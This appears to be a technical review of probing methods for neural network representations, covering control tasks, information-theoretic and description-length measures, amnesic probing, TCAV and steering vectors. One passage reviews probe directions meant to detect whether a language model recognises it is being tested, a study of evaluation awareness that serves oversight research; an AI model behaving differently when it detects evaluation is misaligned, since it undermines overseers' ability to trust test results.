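Both situations occur in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026), which followed 12 properties through the training of two language models. Seven were categories such as parts of speech. For these, each word type had a fixed random label, and many of the same words appeared in training and testing. The control therefore measured memorization, as Hewitt and Liang intended.

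The other five properties were statistics of n-grams, which are single tokens (words or pieces of words) or sequences of two or three. One was the log-probability of a token given the one before it. Wang and colleagues put different n-grams in the training and test sets and drew the random control values separately for each set, so, as they acknowledge, memorizing the training n-grams can't help the control probe. The score is R², the share of variance the probe explains, and a control probe with no useful information should get about 0 or less. Probe selectivity is then roughly the raw R², or higher if the control R² is negative. A selectivity score for parts of speech therefore excludes much more memorization than one for n-grams.

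The new n-grams don't rule out every shortcut. Each two-token sequence in the test set consists of tokens that also appear in training, and

log p(current token | previous token) = log p(current token) + PMI

where PMI, or pointwise mutual information, is what the previous token adds. A probe could memorize roughly how common each token is and use this for new pairs. In the larger model, the best R² was 0.824 for the full log-probability but 0.625 for PMI alone. For three-token sequences it fell from 0.764 to 0.179. A control with one random value per current token would test for this shortcut. The problem matters less for the study's main question, which is when each property becomes readable during training, because subtracting a roughly constant control score doesn't change the timing.

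*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) trains probes to count a given letter in a word and keeps every word and token in the test set out of training. The paper argues that this split serves the same purpose as a control task, because a probe that only memorized words would do no better than chance. This holds for exact memorization, but the probe might still use something that correlates with the count, such as word length, since longer words tend to contain more of any letter.

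### Controls for position

The easiest shortcut for a probe on a language model may be something other than word identity. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They took the hidden state (the activation vector) at each step and inserted it into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled the state "recovering" if the answer was correct and "failed" otherwise. They then trained a linear probe to predict the label from the state.

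States early in the reasoning are recovering more often than later ones, so a probe could do well by working out the position. Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls for this:

- The origin control gives all states at the same position one fixed random label. Positions recur in every question, so this is a close equivalent of Hewitt and Liang's task, with position in place of word type.
- The within-position control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Each position keeps its true success rate, but the link to particular questions disappears.

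The performance measure is AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen recovering state above a randomly chosen failed one. Chance performance is 0.5. The table shows averages over 25 reasoning tasks.

| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

The within-position result is the better measure of how much position contributes, because it uses the real success rates. Its values of 0.552 and 0.532 show that position alone explains little of the probes' performance. Qwen's probe failed on questions about causal judgement, a failure that is not visible in the averages. Its AUROC on these questions was only 0.524, which is 0.021 below the origin control and 0.042 above the within-position control. Neither control tests for word identity, so a probe could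 still benefit from recognising certain words, such as numbers near the end of a calculation.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a similar design for three synthetic tasks. It moves whole sequences of labels from one input to another, so each label keeps its position. Control accuracy stayed at the level that position alone predicts, about 0.50, 0.24 and 0.18, while the real probes scored at least 0.938. A shuffled control can therefore score above chance, because shuffling preserves whatever the researcher holds fixed. The control then measures how accurate a probe can be using that factor alone.

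### Controls for differences between texts

In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) examined whether probes can detect benchmark contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data. The probe has to separate suspect questions from reference questions that were not in the training data. It may succeed because the suspect questions were in that data, or simply because the two sets differ in topic, style or length.

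Random labels can't test for these differences, because shuffling the labels removes the differences along with the familiarity. Braun uses random labels to check for leaks and judge statistical significance, and adds a classifier that receives surface features such as character sequences, punctuation, length and the text's likelihood under an independent model. The natural score is the probe's accuracy minus this classifier's.

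Braun's simulations show that this subtraction can be badly biased. In data with no contamination, a test based on the largest difference in any layer should have raised a false alarm about 5% of the time, but the rate was 3% with 96 surface features, 53% with 400 and 99% with 1,200. Because the number of texts was fixed, classifiers with more features were harder to train, and their accuracy fell from 0.652 to 0.570, which weakened the control and made the probe seem to have found more.

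Braun avoids this bias by testing how accuracy changes from layer to layer. If the weights w given to the layers sum to zero, the control accuracy C cancels out:

Σ w(accuracy − C) = Σ w × accuracy

Surface differences can become easier or harder for a probe to detect in deeper layers. Braun estimates this effect by splitting the reference questions into two groups with different surface features and probing for the difference. On real models, this estimate varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the random results used to judge significance. Including that uncertainty raised the p-value of the only significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745, and no model showed contamination. The same concern applies to any selectivity score, because control accuracy is also an estimate with its own error.

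### Controls for directions that need no training

Some researchers read a concept from activations without training a classifier. They average the activations for two contrasting sets of prompts and use the difference between the averages as a direction. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) studies directions meant to show whether a language model recognises that it is being tested. The usual score is the largest distance between AUROC and 0.5 across layers, measured on a separate set of 400 prompts.

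Such a direction can't memorize the labels of those prompts, but the score has other weaknesses. Choosing the best layer raises the score even for a useless direction. The test and non-test prompts also look so different that a classifier that only counted words separated them with an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.515 when Noël shuffled the labels.

Noël therefore used two controls. The label-randomised control keeps the original method but removes the meaning of the contrast. For pairs of activations aᵢ and bᵢ, it computes

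d = (1/n) Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)

where each sᵢ is +1 or −1 at random. The direction-randomised control replaces the direction with a random one that changes from layer to layer about as gradually as the real directions do.

Noël applied the label-randomised control to published scores for four models, using two prompt formats because the published code contained both. Directions found using randomised labels reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores. No model scored at least two standard deviations above the control in both formats, though one did in one format and two others did in the other. This is strong evidence against treating the published scores as proof of test awareness, though the models may still represent it in some other way.

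The two controls sometimes gave different results. For Noël's own directions, six of seven models scored below the direction-randomised control, but only three scored below the label-randomised one. Noël prefers the label-randomised control because it changes only the labels and is less likely to set too high a threshold.

Neither control removes the influence of the prompts' wording. Noël paired each of six ways of announcing a test with each of six ways of suggesting ordinary use, keeping the task text the same. Across the 36 combinations, the correlation between a model's score and the logarithm of its size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939 in one family of four models. Depending on the wording, a researcher could have concluded that larger models are either more or less aware of being tested.

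## Measuring probes by information and description length

Probe selectivity treats a probe's capacity to memorize as a problem. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should instead use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex it is. Their argument implies that a perfect probe would reveal nothing about the network. Other measures avoid this conclusion by measuring how hard a property is to extract.

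### The case for the most accurate probe

The entropy H(T) of a label T is the average number of bits it takes to state the label. H(T | R) is the average number it still takes when the activations R are known. Mutual information is the difference:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Pimentel and colleagues' argument has four premises:

1. The purpose of probing is to estimate I(T; R), the information that the activations hold about the label.
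2. A probe's cross-entropy, which is its average loss in bits, can't be lower than H(T | R). H(T) minus the loss is therefore a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound.
3. Processing can't add information. For any function f of a sentence S, I(T; f(S)) ≤ I(T; S).
4. A language model such as BERT gives each word in each sentence a different vector, so someone could in principle reconstruct the sentence from the activations.

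The first two premises imply that the best probe is the one with the lowest loss. The other two imply that the activations hold exactly as much information about any label as the sentence does. A perfect probe for parts of speech would therefore measure a property of English, namely how well its sentences determine parts of speech.

Premises 2 and 3 are mathematical results, and premise 4 fails only if two different inputs produce exactly the same vector. Defenders of simple probes reject premise 1, because it ignores how easily a probe can extract the information. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) describes a function that assigns a unique whole number to every sentence. These numbers have the same mutual information with any property as BERT's activations, but they are far less useful. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that probing should not aim to estimate mutual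 information.

Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that BERT may make information easier to extract. They call for a rigorous definition of ease, and their experiments show why one is needed. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence, on part-of-speech tagging in 11 languages. By their own argument, BERT can't hold less information than fastText. But the estimated gain from BERT was positive in only five languages, reaching at most 0.27 bits (Korean), and zero or negative in the other six, falling as low as −0.13 bits (Turkish). They attribute the negative values to the difficulty of training good probes on limited data, which means that even these estimates of information depended on how easy it was to extract.

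Pimentel and colleagues also criticize control tasks, because fixed labels remove the ambiguity that makes real tagging depend on context. A lookup table can solve such a task almost perfectly, so selecting probes for high selectivity means choosing ones that are bad at memorizing. They object that memorization is part of knowing a language. But a probe memorizes labels from its own training data, which is weak evidence of what the network has learned.

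### Counting bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. If a probe assigns probability p to the correct label, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. But the receiver doesn't have the trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to convey it.

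The online code covers this cost indirectly. The sender and receiver start with identical untrained probes and divide the data into blocks. The sender transmits the first block of labels without using a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both sides then train their probes on that block, and the sender uses the trained probe to encode the next one. They repeat this until the receiver has all the labels. The total length is

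L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ₊₁ | xᵢ₊₁)

Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks, and xᵢ₊₁ and yᵢ₊₁ are the activations and labels of the next block.

Suppose there are 16 words and four possible tags. For simplicity, the probe gives every correct tag in a block the same probability.

| Words | Real task | Control task |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | No probe yet: 4 × 2 = 8 bits | No probe yet: 4 × 2 = 8 bits |
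| 5–8 | Probability 0.5: 4 × 1 = 4 bits | Probability 0.25: 4 × 2 = 8 bits |
| 9–16 | Probability 0.71: 8 × 0.5 = 4 bits | Probability 0.5: 8 × 1 = 8 bits |
| Total | 16 bits | 24 bits |

Even if both probes reach the same accuracy after training on all 16 words, the control task has the longer code because its probe needed more examples to learn the labels.

Voita and Titov also use a variational code, which counts the cost of the probe's weights directly:

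L = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β[Σ log₂ p(y | x)]

Here α is a distribution over weights that the sender and receiver agree on in advance, and β is the distribution after training. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them, in bits. Weights that need little precision take fewer bits to encode, and training removes hidden units that take more bits to encode than they save.

### Similar accuracy, different code lengths

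Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task and its control, using an MLP probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The code lengths below are for the online code, in thousands of bits (kbits). Layer 0 is ELMo's input layer, where a word has the same vector in every sentence.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real task | Accuracy, control | Code length, real task | Code length, control |
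|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the control task, but the control labels take 75% more bits to encode. The variational code gives similar results and shows how large a probe each task needs. At layer 0, training reduced the hidden layers to 33 and 49 units for the real task, compared with 214 and 137 for the control.

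Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe settings. At layer 0, accuracy was higher on the control task in eight of them, while the code was always shorter for the real task. They call accuracy wrong in those eight cases, but that depends on whether the question is how much information layer 0 holds about the labels or how hard the labels are to learn. Layer 0 holds more information about the control labels, because word identity completely determines them, whereas a real tag sometimes depends on context. The longer code shows that the control labels are harder to learn.

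Description length also separates trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. In another set of part-of-speech experiments, a probe on layer 1 reached 97.8% accuracy with the trained ELMo and 95.7% with a version whose upper layers had random weights. The online code lengths were 192 and 294 kbits, respectively. The online and variational codes sometimes rank the networks differently. For layer 2 on coreference (deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing), the online code was shorter for the trained network, at 55 kbits compared with 65, but the variational code was slightly shorter for the untrained one, at 54.3 kbits compared with 56.8.

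The amount of data can also change the ranking of layers. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, found that ELMo's layer 0 had a code 12% shorter than layer 1's with 461 labelled examples, but layer 1's code was 43% shorter than layer 0's with 474,838. A layer that lets a probe learn quickly at first can rank below one that eventually allows better predictions.

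Whitney and colleagues therefore fix a target loss ε instead of the amount of data. One of their measures is the smallest number of examples with which the probe reaches the target. Another, surplus description length, adds up the loss above the target as the training set grows:

SDL = Σₙ max(0, L(n) − ε)

L(n) is the expected loss after training on n examples. With a target loss of 0.1, layer 1 needed about 238,000 examples and layer 2 about 475,000, while layer 0 never reached the target. With only 461 examples, both measures indicate that the data are insufficient, but description length still produces a ranking. The researcher must choose the target, and a different choice could change which layer ranks best.

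### Information that a limited probe can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build the limits of the probe into the definition of information. They first choose a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. The V-entropy of Y given X is the lowest expected loss that any predictor in the family can achieve:

H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[x](y)]

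V-information is the reduction in this loss from knowing X:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible predictor, V-information equals ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, processing can create usable information. In the earlier example, two units are each on half the time, and an image shows a dog whenever exactly one of them is on. Together the units have one bit of mutual information with "dog", but no linear probe can do better than guessing, so their linear V-information is zero. If the next layer has a unit that fires when exactly one of the two is on, the linear V-information rises to one bit. That layer has added no information in Pimentel and colleagues' sense, but it has computed something that a linear probe can't compute from the original two units.

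Hewitt and colleagues extend this to what the activations add to a baseline B, such as the input layer:

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R)

To estimate the conditional measure, they train one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline and activations together. The more usual comparison subtracts the baseline's score from the score of the activations alone, which penalises a layer for losing information that the baseline already has. Suppose word identity determines the tag for 90% of words, and a layer encodes only the tags of the other 10%. The usual comparison would rate this layer below the baseline, while the conditional measure would count everything the layer adds.

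In the language model RoBERTa, ordinary comparisons suggested that part-of-speech information declines in later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available in the input layer declines, while the rest persists into deeper layers. Conditional probing did not change the trends across layers for named entities and sentiment.

V-information depends on the choice of probe family, which Hewitt and colleagues treat as a hypothesis about how the network encodes a property. Unlike description length, V-information does not reflect how many examples a probe needs to learn the property.

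### Plotting accuracy against complexity

In principle, researchers could avoid choosing one family by testing many probes. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) plot each probe's accuracy against its complexity and keep those that no other probe beats on both. These probes form the Pareto frontier, and the area under it, called the hypervolume, is a summary score. Three of the paper's four authors also wrote the mutual-information paper, but here they accept that researchers can learn nothing about the activations from accuracy alone.

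They also show that simplicity alone is a poor guide. A very simple probe can use little more than word identity, so it does best with vectors that encode only that. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, either word-identity or fastText vectors gave higher accuracy than BERT at every level of probe complexity, measured by the size of the probe's weights.

Dependency parsing, a harder task that requires working out the grammatical structure of a whole sentence, gave more plausible results. Here they measured complexity by how well a probe could memorize shuffled labels. In English, BERT had a hypervolume of 0.57, compared with 0.40 for fastText and 0.39 for random vectors. BERT led in every language tested except Marathi, where fastText was slightly ahead (0.27 to 0.25).

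The researcher still influences the plot, because each definition of complexity can give a different frontier. The paper objects to description length for a similar reason. The result depends on the distribution of weights assumed in advance, and a researcher could choose one that favours a particular probe. This objection applies directly to the variational code. With the online code, the result depends instead on the choice of probe and training method.

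### One equation for both sides

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, try to reconcile control tasks with the information view. They split a probe's cross-entropy into three parts:

cross-entropy = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p ‖ q)

Here p is the true distribution of labels given the activations and q is the probe's prediction. If H(T) is 3 bits and the loss is 0.5 bits, the activations might hold 2.5 bits of information about the labels and the probe might be perfect, or they might hold 2.9 bits and the probe might fail to use 0.4 of them. Zhu and Rudzicz argue that this supports Hewitt and Liang's distinction between what the activations contain and what the probe has learned. However, a good probe can't make up for missing information, because KL can't be negative. A loss of 0.5 bits therefore guarantees at least 2.5 bits of information, which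 is Pimentel and colleagues' bound.

If researchers measure selectivity by loss instead of accuracy, they subtract the real task's loss from the control's:

control loss − real loss = I(T; R) + KL_control − KL_real + constant

Pimentel and colleagues' alternative keeps the real labels but replaces the activations with a baseline such as fastText vectors. Zhu and Rudzicz show that this method's error is also a difference between two KL terms. They conclude that if the randomisation is perfect, the two methods differ only by terms that don't matter for choosing a probe.

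Their proof assumes that the control labels are independent of the activations, but Hewitt and Liang's labels depend on word type, which the activations encode. This dependence adds a term, I(control label; R), that is the same for every probe on a given layer, so it doesn't affect which probe has the highest loss-based selectivity. But the two methods are no longer exactly equivalent, and the term could matter when comparing layers.

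The experiments also give weaker support than the paper suggests. Zhu and Rudzicz trained probes in over 10,000 configurations and report that the two criteria "highly agree", but the rank correlations between them were only 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. The correlations between accuracy and loss for the same control were similarly low, from 0.06 to 0.18, so the choice between accuracy and loss also changed the ranking of probes considerably.

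The measures also rank ELMo's upper two layers differently for part of speech. Hewitt and Liang's probe selectivity is higher for layer 2. The online code is shorter for layer 1, at 96 kbits against 115, and conditional V-information is also higher for layer 1, but by only 0.01 to 0.02 bits. Subtracting the real code length from the control code length puts layer 2 ahead again, by 602 kbits to 419. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from whether the score rises when a layer makes word identity harder to use.

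### What recent papers report

Recent papers on language models use all of these approaches, and plain scores remain common. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026) reports linear probes with an R² above 0.85 in late layers. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes classifier accuracy as the usual proxy for how accessible information is. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) defines available information as mutual information and uses probe performance as a lower bound on it, as in premise 2.

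*Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) and *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) both use the online code, citing the weaknesses of accuracy, but they define "compression" differently. The first divides the length of a code that uses no probe by the online code length, so higher is better, while the second uses the inverse ratio, so lower is better. The real task in the 16-word example would score 2 in the first paper and 0.5 in the second.

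*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) combines the online code with a control task in a study of a time-series model. By its standard, a selective probe should not compress the control labels at all. That would be too strict for control labels fixed by word type, which probes compressed at least sevenfold in Voita and Titov's experiments.

Barez and colleagues recommend simple probes and control tasks, and description length when accuracy has to be weighed against complexity. They warn that a sufficiently complex probe may construct a property from noise, and they attribute this illusion to small test sets.

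Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, point out that probes for the abilities of language models still mostly learn from correct labels, so Hewitt and Liang's concern remains. They instead train the model itself with random rewards, which contain no information about the correct answers. Given identical responses and rewards, a later checkpoint of OLMo-2 gained an average of 4.5 percentage points on arithmetic, compared with 0.6 for an earlier one. This method doesn't need correct labels for training, but it measures what a model can learn to do rather than what a layer contains.

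A clear case in which the measure changes the conclusion comes from Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*. Garg places each probe score between a floor, which is what simple inputs already predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input can predict. The ceiling makes practical use of the rule that processing can't add information. The normalised score is

(probe R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

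Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies, which requires them to infer how much the true effects vary between studies. The probe predicted the studies' total precision, which depends on that variation. The baseline the probe had to beat used only the reported sampling variances.

| | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Probe R² | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
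| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Normalised score | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The inputs were less informative in the shifted data, and the probe recovered about the same share of the available information as before. R² fell, and the gain over the baseline in conditional probing fell from 0.58 to 0.31. Taken alone, these drops suggest that the representation got worse, because neither measure accounts for the change in the inputs.

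Garg could calculate the floor and ceiling exactly in this experiment, but researchers have to estimate them for ordinary language models. A ceiling estimated too low inflates the score. Garg also compared four well-known probing results with a floor based on the input text alone. The original studies reported that language models encode geographical information, positions in the board game Othello, whether a statement is true, and demographic traits of the user. Some of these claims held up, but the input text largely explained others.

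## Whether a model uses what a probe can read

Probe accuracy, description length and V-information all measure whether information is available in a network, not whether the network uses it. A network may not use what a probe can read, as with the dog unit that later layers gave a weight of zero. It can also use information that a linear probe can't read, as when the next layer combines the two units that jointly detect dogs. To find out what a network uses, researchers have to change its training or its activations and see how that affects its behaviour.

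### Properties the training task didn't require

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some networks only on sentence pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They trained others on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs. In an LSTM that averages its states over the words, a probe distinguished past from present tense with 82.8% accuracy after the restricted training and 82.9% after the ordinary training. The probe's test sentences used verbs that were not in its training data, so memorized verbs don't explain the result.

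Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, accuracy was only about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. It was again nearly the same with and without the restriction.

The restricted data may have included some present-tense sentences, because the automatic tense labels agreed with those of the probing dataset only 89% of the time. A second experiment avoids this problem. Networks received two strings of the letters "a" and "b" and predicted whether they began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a "c" into a random half of the strings. A probe detected which strings contained a "c" well above chance, although the letter was irrelevant to the task. Smaller networks kept less of this information, which suggests that training doesn't force a network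 with spare capacity to discard information the task doesn't require.

### Removing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, remove a property from a trained network's activations and measure the effect on its behaviour:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations.
2. Project the activations so that the classifier's directions disappear.
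3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until none does more than one point better than always choosing the most common label.
4. Run the rest of the network on the reduced activations.

The first three steps are called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Removing many directions can damage the model whatever they encode, so the control removes the same number of random directions. The table shows results for BERT's final layer, which has 768 dimensions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly.

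| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after removing the property | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
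| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probe could read phrase boundaries fairly well, but removing them did not hurt BERT's performance. Removing part of speech did far more damage than removing random directions, which is good evidence that BERT uses the part-of-speech directions. In a version of the experiment where BERT had to guess masked words, removing part of speech reduced accuracy from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns.

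Elazar and colleagues conclude that dependency labels are important too, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Removing the label information removed nearly the whole layer, and random removal did almost as much damage. With masked words, accuracy was 4.67% in both cases, which by their own rule is no evidence that the model uses the labels.

The finding on phrase boundaries also applies only to the final layer, when BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the words were masked, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, compared with 57.3% for random removal, and removing it from a middle layer had a larger effect. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and just carry them to the last one.

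The researchers also tested whether INLP removed more than the intended property by giving BERT the correct labels back and retraining its output layer. For coarse part of speech, accuracy rose to 97.3%, about what the same retraining achieved with nothing removed. For dependency labels, it reached only 73.8%, so INLP had removed other information too. INLP can also leave information behind, because it removes only what a linear classifier can read.

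### Removing one direction

Many studies remove only the direction their probe found. They take a large drop in task accuracy as evidence that the network needs the property, and a small drop as evidence that it doesn't. *Refit the Probe* argues that neither conclusion follows, because the property usually survives the removal.

Suppose a layer stores a binary property y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Setting that coordinate to zero leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read the second copy perfectly. If the network uses the first copy, its accuracy collapses even though the property is still available, whereas if it uses the second, its accuracy doesn't change even though the network depends on the property.

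The experiments used five architectures: a transformer, an LSTM, another recurrent network called a GRU, and two versions of Mamba, which also processes sequences by updating a running state. Each network had four layers with 128 dimensions and learned one of three tasks:

- **Parity:** whether the number of 1s so far is odd.
- **S₃:** the combined effect of a sequence of rearrangements of three objects.
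- **Dyck:** how many brackets are currently open.

There were 60 networks, with four random seeds for each combination. After one direction was removed, a refitted probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of them. The probe's accuracy stayed at 1.000 for the transformer on Dyck and went from 0.987 to 0.988 for Mamba on Parity. On Dyck, removing the direction made the networks lose close to a third of their task accuracy, although the refitted probe was as accurate as before.

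*Refit the Probe* then used INLP to remove up to 100 directions and measured

relative loss = (original accuracy − accuracy after removal) / (original accuracy − chance)

The table shows some of the results, averaged over the seeds.

| Task and network | Directions removed | Accuracy of a new probe (chance) | Relative loss | Loss from random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.52 (0.50) | 0.97 | 0.00 |
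| S₃, Mamba-2 | 77 | 0.18 (0.17) | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Parity, Mamba | 72 | 0.51 (0.50) | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Parity, LSTM | 100 | 0.86 (0.50) | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Dyck, transformer | 100 | 0.31 (0.09) | 0.93 | 0.59 |

On Parity and S₃, the paper reports losses of at most 4.9% from removing one direction, but of 78% to 98% from removing the larger set in nine of ten combinations. It concludes that representations which had seemed unused were in fact essential. (An appendix gives larger losses from removing one direction on Parity, 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer, so the contrast may be smaller than the main text suggests.)

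The two Mamba-2 results are strong evidence of use, since the new probe was close to chance and random removal did almost nothing. But in 12 of the 15 combinations, some or all runs reached the limit of 100 directions before the probe fell to chance. For the LSTM on Parity, the new probe was still 86% accurate, so the network's collapse doesn't show that it failed because the property was unavailable. The paper makes the same objection to removing one direction. On Dyck, removing 100 random directions was also very harmful. The comparison was clearer with only 32 directions, where the transformer's loss was 0.83, compared with 0.04 for random removal.

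One Mamba network showed the opposite pattern on Parity. After 23 directions were removed, a new linear probe performed at chance, but the network still solved the task. The network may have used information that a linear probe could not read. This is puzzling, though, because the directions were removed in the last of the four layers, which leaves little later computation to recover the answer.

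Larger pretrained models, fine-tuned on the same tasks, gave similar results. Removing up to 256 directions on Parity led to a relative loss of 0.71 in Pythia-160M and 0.89 in Mamba-130M, compared with less than 0.03 for random directions. The removal was usually incomplete here too, as the probe fell to chance in only 4 of 16 runs across Parity and Dyck.

### Ablating the units a probe reads best

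*Much Easier Said Than Done* (Hayne, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) compares groups of units in AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. For each layer and image class, the researchers sorted the units into 16 groups of equal size by class selectivity and overall activity. They trained a linear probe on each group, then set the group's activations to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking.

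Probes did best with units that responded either much more or much less to the class than to other images. Ablating the units that responded much less had no effect on the network's ability to recognise the class. Ablation did the most harm when the units were both selective for the class and highly active. In AlexNet's third convolutional layer, removing a group of such units lowered "bookcase" by nearly 300 places. Hayne and colleagues conclude that methods based on linear probes may find directions that have little effect on performance.

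Part of this mismatch may come from the ablation method. Units that respond much less to one class than to others are often nearly inactive on that class's images, so setting them to zero changes little. The network could still use their inactivity as evidence for the class, and forcing them to activate would be a better test of this. Zeroing a very active unit is also a larger change than zeroing a less active one, which could explain some of the link between activity and damage.

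### Pushing activations towards a concept

Another option is to add a little of a concept instead of removing it. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, call their version Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). To test whether stripes matter for "zebra", they train a linear classifier to separate a layer's activations for striped images from those for random images. The concept activation vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped images. For each zebra image x, they calculate

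S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the layer's activation vector and h is the network's score for "zebra" as a function of it. S(x) is positive if a small step along v would raise that score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which this is the case:

TCAV = (number of zebra images with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra images)

The TCAV score is the fraction of images for which S(x) is positive, so it doesn't depend on the size of the effect. If S(x) is 0.001 for 90 images and −5 for the other 10, the score is 0.9, although the average effect is negative. The score also measures only the effect of small changes to the original activations.

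Any set of images, even a random one, gives a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore train the classifier many times, typically 500, with different random images. They then use a two-sided t-test, corrected for multiple comparisons, to check whether the mean TCAV score differs from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) instead compares the scores with those of vectors trained to separate one random set from another. This is safer because the random scores are often close to 0.5 but needn't be.

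A significant effect can still be very small. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 over 500 independent runs, their mean has a standard error of 0.009, so a mean of 0.53 would be significant. In the procedure that *Explaining Explainability* describes, every run uses the same concept images, so the test can't show whether a different set of striped images would change the result.

Averaging the scores over several runs, as *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) describes, reduces the noise but doesn't remove its cause. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) traces the noise to the jump in the score at S(x) = 0. If stripes have no effect and the gradient is the same for every zebra image, small errors in v give S(x) the same sign for every image. The TCAV score is then 0 or 1, with equal probability if the errors are symmetric. More training images make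 v more accurate, but the score can still flip as long as any error remains.

Schnoor and colleagues replace each yes-or-no vote with Φ(αS(x)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and α controls how sharply the vote changes around S(x) = 0. Values of S(x) near zero then count as about half a vote, and the score for a neutral concept approaches 0.5 as v improves. They also advise against dividing a fixed supply of images among many runs, because this makes each vector noisier. Under their Gaussian model, one vector trained on all the images can match the average multi-run score with no more variance.

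### Steering a task when no decoder finds the answer

The push can also be large enough to change what a model does. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) studied function vectors, directions that make a language model perform a task. He computed each vector by subtracting a model's average activation on prompts without examples from its average on prompts with worked examples. He then added a multiple of it to the activations for a new prompt without examples. The study covered 12 tasks, such as naming capitals or forming plurals, in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

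Nadaf also tried to read the correct answer from the unsteered activations with the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to an earlier layer and needs no training. He counted an answer as readable if the correct token was among the top ten for more than 10% of examples at some layer. Steering worked but the logit lens failed in 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, while the reverse happened in only three.

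A small MLP probe, trained on some words and tested on others, recovered the answer in five of those ten cases. Its control task gave each word a random label from the same task. The table shows some of the ten cases and, for comparison, two where the logit lens succeeded.

| Task and model | Steering accuracy | Logit lens | MLP probe | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, Llama Base | 0.88 | 0.056 | 0.396 | 0.125 |
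| First letters, Llama Base | 0.46 | 0.000 | 0.331 | 0.309 |
| Object colours, Llama Base | 0.48 | 0.024 | 0.824 | 0.882 |
| Object colours, Gemma Base | 0.84 | 0.729 | 0.882 | 0.963 |
| Past tense, Mistral Base | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.035 |

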